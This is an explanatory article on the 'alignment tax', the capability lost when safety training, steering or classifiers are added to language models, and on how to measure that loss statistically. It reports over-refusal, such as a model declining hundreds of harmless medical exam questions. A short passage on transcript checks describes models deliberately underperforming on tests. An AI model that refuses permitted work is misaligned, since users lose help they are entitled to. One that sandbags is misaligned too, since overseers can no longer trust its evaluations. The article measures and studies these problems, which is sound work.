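# Capability loss from AI safety interventions, and thresholds for release

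## What a safety intervention is and what it can cost

A safety intervention is any change to a language model, or to the system around it, that a developer makes to reduce harmful behaviour. The developer may train the model further, adjust its internal activity while it runs, or add a filter that checks requests and answers. Any of these can make the model worse at ordinary work such as arithmetic, translation or programming. Capability loss is how much worse the model does at such work than a reference model, which is the same model without the intervention. Researchers usually call this loss the "alignment tax" or "safety tax".

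### How a language model gets its abilities

The first stage of training a large language model is pretraining. The developer adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it can predict the next word or word fragment well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. But predicting web text is different from helping someone. When researchers at OpenAI asked the pretrained model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments instead of a story.

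Fine-tuning closes that gap by training the finished model further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes on to use people's judgements of the model's own answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

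1. The contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. From the rankings the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number. The difference between two answers' numbers represents the log odds that a person will prefer one to the other.
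3. The fine-tuned model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the weights towards whatever scored well. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from its state after the first step.

The final training run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's pretraining did, and 85% of the time the contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's. Developers use late training for safety because a small amount can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but for the same reason it can also damage the model's capabilities.

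### Safety fine-tuning, steering and classifiers

Safety fine-tuning applies these same tools to examples or rewards that favour safe behaviour, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence as supervised fine-tuning followed by either RLHF or direct preference optimization, a related method that learns from the human comparisons without a separate reward model. This training changes the model's weights, so every later answer comes from the altered model, including answers unrelated to safety.

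Steering leaves the weights alone and acts while the model runs. At each layer of its computation the model holds a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Much steering work rests on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, cites evidence that refusal takes up roughly one such direction. Someone who has found it can push the model towards refusing by replacing the activations $h$ with

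$$h' = h + s\,v,$$

where $v$ is the direction and $s$ the steering strength. The same activations carry everything else the model is computing, so a strong enough push disturbs that as well.

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads the request or the answer and flags what looks dangerous. The system can then refuse, cut the answer short, or hand the request to a less capable model (fallback). The main model keeps all its abilities, but when the classifier wrongly flags a harmless question, the user gets a refusal (over-refusal) or a weaker answer. Sun and colleagues add that steering and external guards both make the system slower and more complex, which accuracy scores don't measure.

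### What the benchmarks test

Developers check whether an intervention has made a model worse in general by running the model on broad benchmarks. A broad benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with checkable answers, varied enough that the score reflects more than one narrow skill.

MMLU is the classic example. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced it as a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% at the time. The paper estimates expert accuracy at about 89.8%, a figure based partly on educated guesses.

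GPQA Diamond covers fewer subjects in more depth. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the hardest part of a set of 448 written by specialists. A question got into the Diamond subset only if both expert checkers answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts did not. On the full set, those non-experts answered 34% correctly, even though they had free use of the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

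*SWE-bench* (2023) tests the kind of programming people are paid to do, using 2,294 problems from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 widely used Python projects. The model receives the whole codebase and a description of the problem, and has to edit the code to resolve it, which often requires coordinated changes in several files. The best model at launch, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

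Those early scores are now out of date. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found leading models at or above the human level on MMLU and at or near it on GPQA Diamond. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, the best models went from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to almost 100% in 2025. A test is saturated when scores are too high to distinguish one model from another. Saturation makes it harder to check whether a safer model has lost capability, because two versions can both score near the ceiling and still differ on harder work that the test does not cover.

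### Capability loss as a number

The definition is a subtraction. If $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's score on a benchmark and $S_{\text{safe}}$ the safer model's score on the same benchmark, then

$$\text{capability loss} = S_{\text{ref}} - S_{\text{safe}}.$$

Sun and colleagues use this formula for the alignment tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for the safety training of reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering), reverses the subtraction and calls the result a tax only when it is negative. In the formula above, a positive result means the model got worse, and a negative result, which does occur, means it improved.

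Suppose the reference model answers 70% of a benchmark correctly and the safer model answers 68%. The capability loss is 2 percentage points, and the relative loss is 2 divided by 70, or about 2.9%. A reader who sees "a 3% loss" in a press release cannot tell which is meant. For the same point loss, the relative loss is larger when the starting score is lower. A drop from 20% to 18% is also 2 points, but it is a relative loss of 10%. Percentage points are the better default because readers can check them directly against the two scores. The number of questions in the benchmark also matters. A 2-point loss is about four questions on GPQA Diamond, few enough for chance alone to produce the difference, and about 280 on MMLU's main test set of 14,079.

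The measured capability loss depends on the reference model as well as the formula. Sun and colleagues write their formula with the pretrained model as the reference, whereas *SAVeR$^2$* starts from a reasoning model just before its safety training. A comparison with the pretrained model includes the effects of all later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. Anyone deciding on a release needs to compare models that differ only in the safety step.

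### Where "alignment tax" comes from

The term *alignment tax* predates the measurements. Wiktionary traces it to an August 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply as competent as possible.

Two years later Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested this worry experimentally in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits them as the first to study it. Their intervention, at the AI developer Anthropic, was minimal, just a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaves politely, helpfully and accurately. They ran programming tests with and without it. Small models wrote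 worse code with the prompt, while the two largest wrote better code, and they headed these results "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". The prompt also made models of every size slightly worse on a word-prediction test. Askell and colleagues warned that heavier interventions might well reduce performance more.

Ouyang and colleagues then used the term for what RLHF had done to GPT-3, and it caught on. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) broadened it to cover the money and labour spent on alignment and the delay before release, as well as lost performance. Leike, a co-author of the InstructGPT work, guessed that InstructGPT had cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Leike also proposed measuring lost performance in compute. For example, if the aligned model needs two attempts at every task to match the original's single attempt, the tax is 100%. That figure is useful for a company's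 accounts, but it assumes that extra attempts can recover the lost ability. "Safety tax" came into use particularly for reasoning models, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as synonyms.

### Intended and collateral loss

Safety interventions are meant to remove some of a model's capabilities. Askell and colleagues wrote that an assistant should politely refuse when someone asks for help with building a bomb. A model that stops giving that help has become less capable in a way its developer wanted, which is intended loss. Collateral loss is any other harm the intervention does to the model's performance, such as worse arithmetic, clumsier translation, or refusals of harmless requests.

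InstructGPT is an unusually clear example of collateral loss, the unwanted loss of abilities unrelated to safety. After RLHF it did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and French-to-English translation. It did not learn to refuse dangerous requests in the process, because Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and it still followed most harmful instructions. Refusal training can do more damage. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that two reasoning models lost about 15 points of reasoning accuracy after training on a set of direct refusals.

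Intended and collateral losses are harder to separate in fields where dangerous and ordinary knowledge overlap. A model trained to withhold help with pathogens may also do worse on the biology questions in GPQA Diamond. If it now fails a question about how cells repair DNA, the loss is collateral, but the developer may have wanted it to decline a question about making a virus spread more easily. The overall score counts both as wrong answers. The developer therefore has to decide which topics the intervention is meant to affect before looking at the results, and report those topics separately. Otherwise, it is too easy to claim afterwards that an unwelcome drop was intentional.

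### Why the cost matters

Ouyang and colleagues gave the standard reason for caring about an alignment tax. It makes unaligned but more capable models more attractive. Developers may never adopt a technique whose tax is high, in which case it protects nobody.

Leike considered a market in which several companies sell about equally capable models. If one company makes its model safer but worse at programming, customers who care about programming have a reason to switch, and switching is easy. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. Competition has, if anything, tightened since. According to Stanford HAI, the best models of four companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. With a 25-point gap, the stronger model wins only about 53% of the votes, so a company could lose its place after a modest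 capability loss.

The evidence that customers leave over safety measures is weaker than the argument that they would. Leike's example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses, while its less restricted rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney found more users. Leike conceded that the products differed in other ways too. On the other side, most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, despite its losses on reading tests, because it did what they asked. But that preference is little guide to how customers react to refusals and content restrictions, which make a model more annoying to use when they misfire. Because the pressure is commercial, it is also weaker when a model isn't being sold. For AI systems that do safety research inside a laboratory, Leike thought a tenfold or even a hundredfold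 tax in computing might be acceptable.

The LessWrong entry *alignment tax* describes an extreme case, "Max Tax", in which aligning a system destroys all its performance and the only choices are an unaligned system or none. It places the likely reality somewhere between that and no tax at all, and gives two responses from Christiano. The first is for developers and governments to be willing to accept the tax and hold a system back until it is aligned. Developers' own safety policies require something similar when they call for stronger safeguards on models that pass a dangerous-capability threshold. The second is for researchers to reduce the tax, so that less depends on anyone's willingness to accept it.

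## Measuring the loss

Before a developer can accept or try to reduce an alignment tax, someone has to measure it. The tester runs a reference model and the safer model on the same tests under the same conditions, works out why any score fell, and checks whether chance alone could explain the difference.

### Choosing the reference model

A comparison with the pretrained model cannot isolate the effect of the safety step. It is also hard to run fairly, because a pretrained model has not been trained to respond in a chat format. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of alignment that begins in pretraining, tested its fine-tuned models on MMLU questions in a chat template, the markup that separates the user's words from the model's, but tested its pretrained models without one. Some of the gap between their scores may therefore come from the difference in prompts. Despite their formula,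 Sun and colleagues start their experiments from versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 that already follow instructions, so their figures cover only the safety training they added.

Comparing a model with a version that had no refusal training comes closest to isolating the effect of safety training. Developers use these "helpful-only" versions to find dangerous abilities that refusals would hide. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the technical report published with the model), Anthropic (2026) describes testing several helpful-only snapshots alongside snapshots that had received broad safety training. The comparison isolates the effect only if both versions share the rest of their training. Outsiders can rarely run it, since a company has good reason not to release a model that refuses almost nothing.

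Developers sometimes offer one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model, with extra safeguards on Fable in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A difference between their scores measures the capability lost to those extra safeguards, but not any loss from the safety training they share.

The previous release is the easiest reference to obtain, and it is the one customers care about because they would be giving it up. But a new release usually differs in many ways, and general progress can hide a large loss. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Fable 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on 2,450 specialist medical exam questions. Fable 5 scored 57.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 52.7%, a 5-point gain that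 hides the effect of refusals. Fable 5 refused 305 of the questions, about one in eight, while Opus 4.8 refused almost none.

Researchers with enough computing power can train their own reference model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the training data about AI systems. Each run took about 20,000 hours of high-end AI chip time, and a frontier model would need far more. For a release decision, the practical choice is to use the same model without the intervention as the main reference and report results for the previous release beside it.

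### Keeping everything else the same

A fair comparison requires the same prompts, tools, answer-length limit, scoring program and reasoning effort for both models. Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning tends to raise scores on hard problems, so a higher setting for the safer model can hide a loss.

Even a trivial difference in the prompt can change many answers. The chat templates of many open models insert today's date into hidden text before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) ran six models on four benchmarks and changed only that date, using dates between 2024 and 2026. Between two dates, a median of 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong, although the correct answers did not depend on the date. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Scores changed by a median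 of only 2.3 points, because most of the switches cancelled out. That is about two of the 96 questions in each test, but it may still be more than the loss a developer is looking for.

Zahran and colleagues audited 11 evaluation programs. None fixes the date by default, and most do not save the full prompt. When the researchers held the date and the rest of the set-up constant, repeat runs matched byte for byte. A tester should therefore fix the date and save the full prompt each model receives.

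Identical settings can still favour one model. A prompt that engineers spent months tuning on the reference model may suit the safer model less well. Tice and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the settings that worked best for their models as a group and using them for every model.

### Choosing the tests

Safety training can damage one skill without affecting another, so the tests need to cover the main kinds of work people will give the model.

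| Area | Possible tests | Point to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, GPQA Diamond | Leading models are near the ceiling |
| Mathematics | GSM8K (school word problems), AIME (competition problems) | The same answer can take many written forms |
| Code | HumanEval (short Python functions), SWE-bench Verified | HumanEval has only 164 problems |
| Instruction following | IFEval (instructions a program can check) | Extra warnings or caveats can break a length or format rule |
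| Open-ended writing | People or a judge model choose between the two versions' answers | No answer key exists, and judges have biases |
| Long tasks | Multi-step work with tools | Results vary from run to run, and each run is expensive |

A saturated test is not useful for measuring loss because it leaves the reference model's score no room to fall. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (2025) makes old tests harder by presenting questions in pairs. On paired questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, GPT-4o mini got only a third as many right as it had originally. But pairing may simply confuse models, so a fall in score on paired questions does not necessarily mean a loss of knowledge.

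A benchmark is a poor measure of capability loss when the model's score is close to random guessing. Sun and colleagues put an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through two stages of safety training, and its GPQA score rose from 22.9% to 26.9%. Both scores are near the level of random guessing, so the gain is probably noise, and the benchmark would not have detected a loss.

The same experiment shows why each test's score should be reported separately. The model lost only 2 points on MMLU, which tests knowledge, but its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by 24 points, from 67.3% to 43.3%.

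Averages hide losses in the same way. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems throughout pretraining, and the model's average over seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45%. They called the safety tax minimal, but the model lost 11 points on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and another 11 on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, while its IFEval score did not change. Gains can make an average even more misleading. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), fine-tuning a model to refuse in a more psychologically informed way lowered its MMLU score by about 4 points and raised its score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, by 3. The average of the two fell by only half a point. A developer should report results for every area, with the largest loss next to the average.

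### Three causes of a lower score

A model can lose points because it can no longer work out the answer, because it refuses a harmless question, or because it gives the right answer in a form the scoring program rejects. A benchmark normally marks all of these wrong. Each problem needs a different fix, so the tester has to separate them.

Refusals can look like lost ability. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Fable 5 scored 79.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 95.0%. Okonkwo and colleagues logged refusals separately and found that Fable 5 refused 222 questions and scored 96.6% on the rest. Without refusals, its score would be between 79.7%, if it got all 222 wrong, and 97.2%, if it got them all right. It would probably be close to the upper figure, because all three comparison models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got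 wrong.

An answered-only score excludes the questions a model refused, though they still count for the other models. If those questions are harder than the rest, the safer model gets an unfair advantage, which the tester can remove by scoring the reference model on only the questions the safer model answered. No correction helps when refusals are very common. On RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable 5 refused so often that only six answers were left to score.

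Testers can also separate refusal from ignorance by repeating a declined question and requiring an answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) did this with factual questions that models had first been allowed to decline. The method works when the model is only being cautious about being wrong. It works less well against safety refusals. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the RareBench prompt more neutrally, Fable 5 still refused 91% of the questions it had refused before. If a classifier is blocking the answers, the developer can switch it off for the test. The tester should also record which model produced each answer, in case some came from a fallback model.

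Format errors can also cause large drops in measured capability. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, gave a model further pretraining and saw its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, drop by almost half, to 25.1%. In the transcripts, the model often reached the right answer and then kept writing, because a training setting had stopped it from learning when to end a text. Correcting that setting, with the data unchanged, raised the score to 66.4%, above where it had started. This was not safety training, but any further training can change how a model finishes or lays out its answers.

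Strict scoring programs add to the problem by marking correct answers wrong. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end with "Final answer:" and scored them on 15 tasks with ordinary text-matching rules. On mathematics, the rules understated the accuracy of the largest Llama 3 model by about 30 points, almost entirely because they could not find its answer. On questions about a given passage, the largest Gemma 3 model followed the format almost perfectly but still lost about 29 points because the rules did not recognise correct answers. If safety training changed a model's phrasing, errors this large would outweigh most alignment taxes.

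The remedy is to rescore both versions based on the meaning of their answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with the correct one, and its labels matched human labels 97.5% of the time. If the loss disappears after rescoring, the model still has the ability. But a business that feeds the answers into other software may still have a problem, since that software may be as strict as the original scoring rules.

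### Reading the failures

Automatic checks can't replace reading what the models wrote. The most informative answers to read are those to questions that the reference model got right and the safer model got wrong. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) offers a workable routine. The paper inspected very low-scoring results and sorted them into poor work, good work that the scoring program had rejected, and unclear cases that needed a closer look, then repaired the program and reran the tests. In a comparison of two models, the repair has to apply to both, or it will itself create a difference in their scores.

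*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked its answer-reading program by hand on 500 responses and found that it succeeded on 98.7% of them. Among the failures, 47% contained contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of words or word fragments, and 22% were malfunctions such as endless repetition. The study left unreadable responses out of its accuracy figures. Doing so would be a mistake when measuring capability loss, because if a safer model broke down more often, the figures would omit its worst failures.

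Reading transcripts can also reveal that a model is holding back on purpose. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's description of one such check on its dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from several snapshots of the model, including a helpful-only one, and had another Claude model grade each for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. The same check would work on ordinary benchmarks, although a grading model can miss a deliberate error that looks like an honest mistake.

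### Over-refusal tests

Ordinary benchmarks contain few questions that sound dangerous, so they can miss over-refusal. Dedicated tests use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

XSTest, a widely used test set, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports the refusal rates for the two groups separately. The separation matters because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the unsafe prompts. Over-refusal is the refusal rate on the safe prompts, and the loss is the increase in that rate over the reference model's.

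*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 7,664 prompts from ten public sets through six models and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated. A good result on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer harmless questions elsewhere, such as the medical questions that Fable 5 refused. Developers need new prompts from fields close to the ones they restrict, as well as ordinary requests. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested everyday instructions and sorted the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals.

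A yes-or-no label would miss some of that loss. The grading scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) runs from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a reply that refuses even safe related requests or scolds the user. Level 2 includes answers that hedge and omit key details, which a search for "I can't" would count as full compliance. Since the graders are usually language models, the Door-in-the-Face study counted a refusal only when two judges from different model families agreed. It also kept a separate log of blocks by the provider's classifier, since retraining the model will not fix those.

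### The paired standard error

Suppose the safer model scores 1 point lower once the tester has dealt with refusals and format errors. The tester then needs to establish whether another equally good set of questions would have given the same result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error estimates how much the measured loss would typically vary between such samples.

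Because both models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. Give each question a value of 1 if the reference model was right and the safer model wrong, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. The average of these values is the capability loss. If $p_{\text{worse}}$ is the share of questions that turned wrong and $p_{\text{better}}$ the share that turned right, then

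$$\text{loss} = p_{\text{worse}} - p_{\text{better}}.$$

The variance of the values is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every changed answer has a square of 1, so the average of the squares is simply the share of answers that changed. Dividing the variance by the number of questions $n$ and taking the square root gives the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{worse}} + p_{\text{better}} - (p_{\text{worse}} - p_{\text{better}})^2}{n}}.$$

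*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this variance to detect damage from methods that make models cheaper to run. The same arithmetic applies to a safety intervention.

If an intervention turns 3% of a model's MMLU answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 1 point. The change per question has a variance of 0.03 + 0.02 − 0.01², or 0.0499. The commonly distributed copy of the MMLU test set has 14,042 questions, so the standard error is the square root of 0.0499/14,042, which is about 0.0019, or 0.19 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.6 to 1.4 points. The loss is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions.

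On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the same percentages give a standard error of about 1.6 points. The interval runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 4, so the test cannot establish that the model got worse. About six answers (3%) would change from right to wrong and about four (2%) from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, at least six of the ten would be for the worse 38% of the time. The test would need about 2,000 questions to reduce the standard error to half a point, which would put a 1-point loss two standard errors from zero.

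Ignoring the pairing loses most of this precision. If the two MMLU scores were 70% and 69% and the tester treated them as coming from unrelated sets of questions, the standard error would be 0.55 points instead of 0.19. The interval would then include zero, and the tester would mistake a real loss for noise. Kübler and colleagues calculate that in a typical case, with accuracy around 50% and 10% of answers changing, this mistake makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

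Questions on which both models always agree take compute to run but give almost no information about the difference between the models. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions whose answers are unlikely to change, and they cut MMLU-Pro almost in half while keeping most of the questions whose answers did change. The shorter test is good for detecting a loss, but it exaggerates the size in percentage points because the same number of changed answers makes up a larger share of the test. A developer who wants to report the size of the loss still needs the full set.

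### Repeated runs

Most models generate text partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise, because the questions stay the same.

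In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Repeats help more when two closely related models answer the same questions, because pairing their results removes much of the data noise (from the choice of questions) and leaves mostly prediction noise (from variation in each model's answers). Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired comparison with one run per model can detect a difference between two typical models only if it is about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

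To calculate the standard error with repeated runs, the tester first averages each model's results on each question and then subtracts one average from the other. This gives one difference $d_i$ per question, and Miller's general formula applies:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference. Five answers to one question still count as one question, and treating them as five would make the result look more certain than it is. Groups of questions about the same passage need a similar correction. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error for a model's score was three times the naive one.

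Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to remove prediction noise. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. The test should use the temperature that users will get.

Running long tasks repeatedly is expensive. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in one scenario takes about 100 runs. Checking 50 scenarios separately would therefore take 5,000 runs and cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. A developer who needs only the average across all 50 can run each one far fewer times. Bhardwaj also tested a method that checks the results after each run and stops once the evidence is strong enough, which reduced the number of runs by 78%.

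Even a very small standard error applies only to the two models tested. Training the safer version again from a different random starting point might produce a different capability loss, and Tice and colleagues did not have the resources to measure this variation. It matters little to a developer deciding whether to release one finished model, but is very important for estimating how much a safety method usually reduces capability.

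## What safety fine-tuning costs, and why

Researchers have measured losses in average accuracy ranging from zero to about 39 percentage points after safety fine-tuning, and a loss of 71 points on one mathematics test. One cause is that a model uses the same weights for refusing requests as for arithmetic and translation, so safety training that changes those weights can make the model worse at other tasks.

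### Conflicting gradients

Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model's answers are far from the ones the developer wants. (Capability loss, by contrast, is a fall in test scores.) Safety fine-tuning reduces the safety loss $L_s$, which the developer computes from safety examples. The developer can compute a general loss $L_g$ from ordinary tasks in the same way, but plain safety fine-tuning does not use it.

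The gradient of a loss has one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. To lower the safety loss, training moves the weights $\theta$ a short distance against the safety gradient $g_s$:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,g_s,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For a small step, the general loss changes by roughly the general gradient $g_g$ multiplied by the step, weight by weight, and added up. That sum is a dot product:

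$$\Delta L_g \approx g_g\cdot\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(g_g\cdot g_s).$$

A safety step lowers the general loss if the dot product of the safety and general-loss gradients is positive, leaves it about the same if the dot product is zero, and raises it if the dot product is negative, which means the gradients conflict.

If a model has only two weights, a general gradient of (1, 0), a safety gradient of (−0.5, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, one safety step changes the weights by (0.05, −0.1). The dot product of the gradients is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5, so the general loss rises by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while the safety loss falls by about 0.125. All the damage comes from the first weight, which the step moves in the direction that raises the general loss. With a safety gradient of (0.5, 1), the general loss would instead fall by 0.05, which is why safety training sometimes improves a model.

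The formula is an approximation, because the gradients change as the weights move. The error grows with the square of the step size, so a high learning rate can reduce capabilities even when the gradients don't conflict.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues use this formula to explain part of the alignment tax, and *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same term for the reinforcement learning of reasoning models. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also tested their explanation on Qwen2.5-7B. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 safety examples lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 64.3% to 57.3%. When they repeated the training but removed the part of each update that lay along the gradients of some general-purpose data, the score was 63.0%. Conflicting gradients therefore probably caused most of the loss.

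On AdvGLUE, a test of language understanding that uses deliberately altered text, the correction barely helped. The score fell from 77.6% to 69.5% without it and to 69.7% with it. The general-purpose data covered helpfulness and truthfulness, so the correction may not have protected the skills AdvGLUE needs. But Sun, Zhang and colleagues include poor data, badly calibrated refusals and training settings among the possible causes of the loss.

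### Forgetting, and InstructGPT's regressions

A single conflicting step does little harm. If a step damaged the model's French during pretraining, the model would soon see more French text, and training on it would repair the damage. A safety dataset may contain no French, in which case later steps don't repair the damage and it accumulates. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

InstructGPT is the classic case of a model losing capabilities in fine-tuning. After RLHF, it did worse on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag and a 2015 set of French-to-English translations. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing updates on pretraining text into the RLHF, and their contractors liked the resulting answers just as much. This is good evidence that the losses came from forgetting, since the model largely kept its old skills when training still included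 pretraining text.

The same training made InstructGPT better at other things. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, versus 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how much capability safety training removes, because it was compared with a raw pretrained model and its training put helpfulness first.

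More recent experiments show that safety training can make a model lose some skills more than others. Sun, Zhang and colleagues gave their fine-tuned Qwen model a second stage of safety training, direct preference optimization, and its IFEval score fell further, from 57.3% to 51.9%. IFEval tests how well a model follows detailed instructions about how to write an answer. As with their Llama model, the score on MMLU, a test made up of four-option multiple-choice questions, hardly changed, going from 73.5% before any safety training to 72.1% after both stages.

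### "Safety Tax"

The largest losses come from reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology started from s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Other researchers had made it by fine-tuning a Qwen chat model on worked examples of reasoning. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned all its weights on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, going through the set five times. They did this separately with two datasets:

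- **DirectRefusal** gives every request the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.
- **SafeChain** gives each request its own long chain of reasoning, which a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 had written. Huang and colleagues used a sample from a larger existing set.

To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 1,000 new harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers. To measure reasoning, they used AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500, a set of 500 difficult mathematics problems. All figures in the table are percentages.

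| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model (the reference) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points. This left the model about 8 points below the chat model it came from, so ten minutes of training on eight GPUs more than erased the gain from its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the prompts, nearly twice the chat model's rate.

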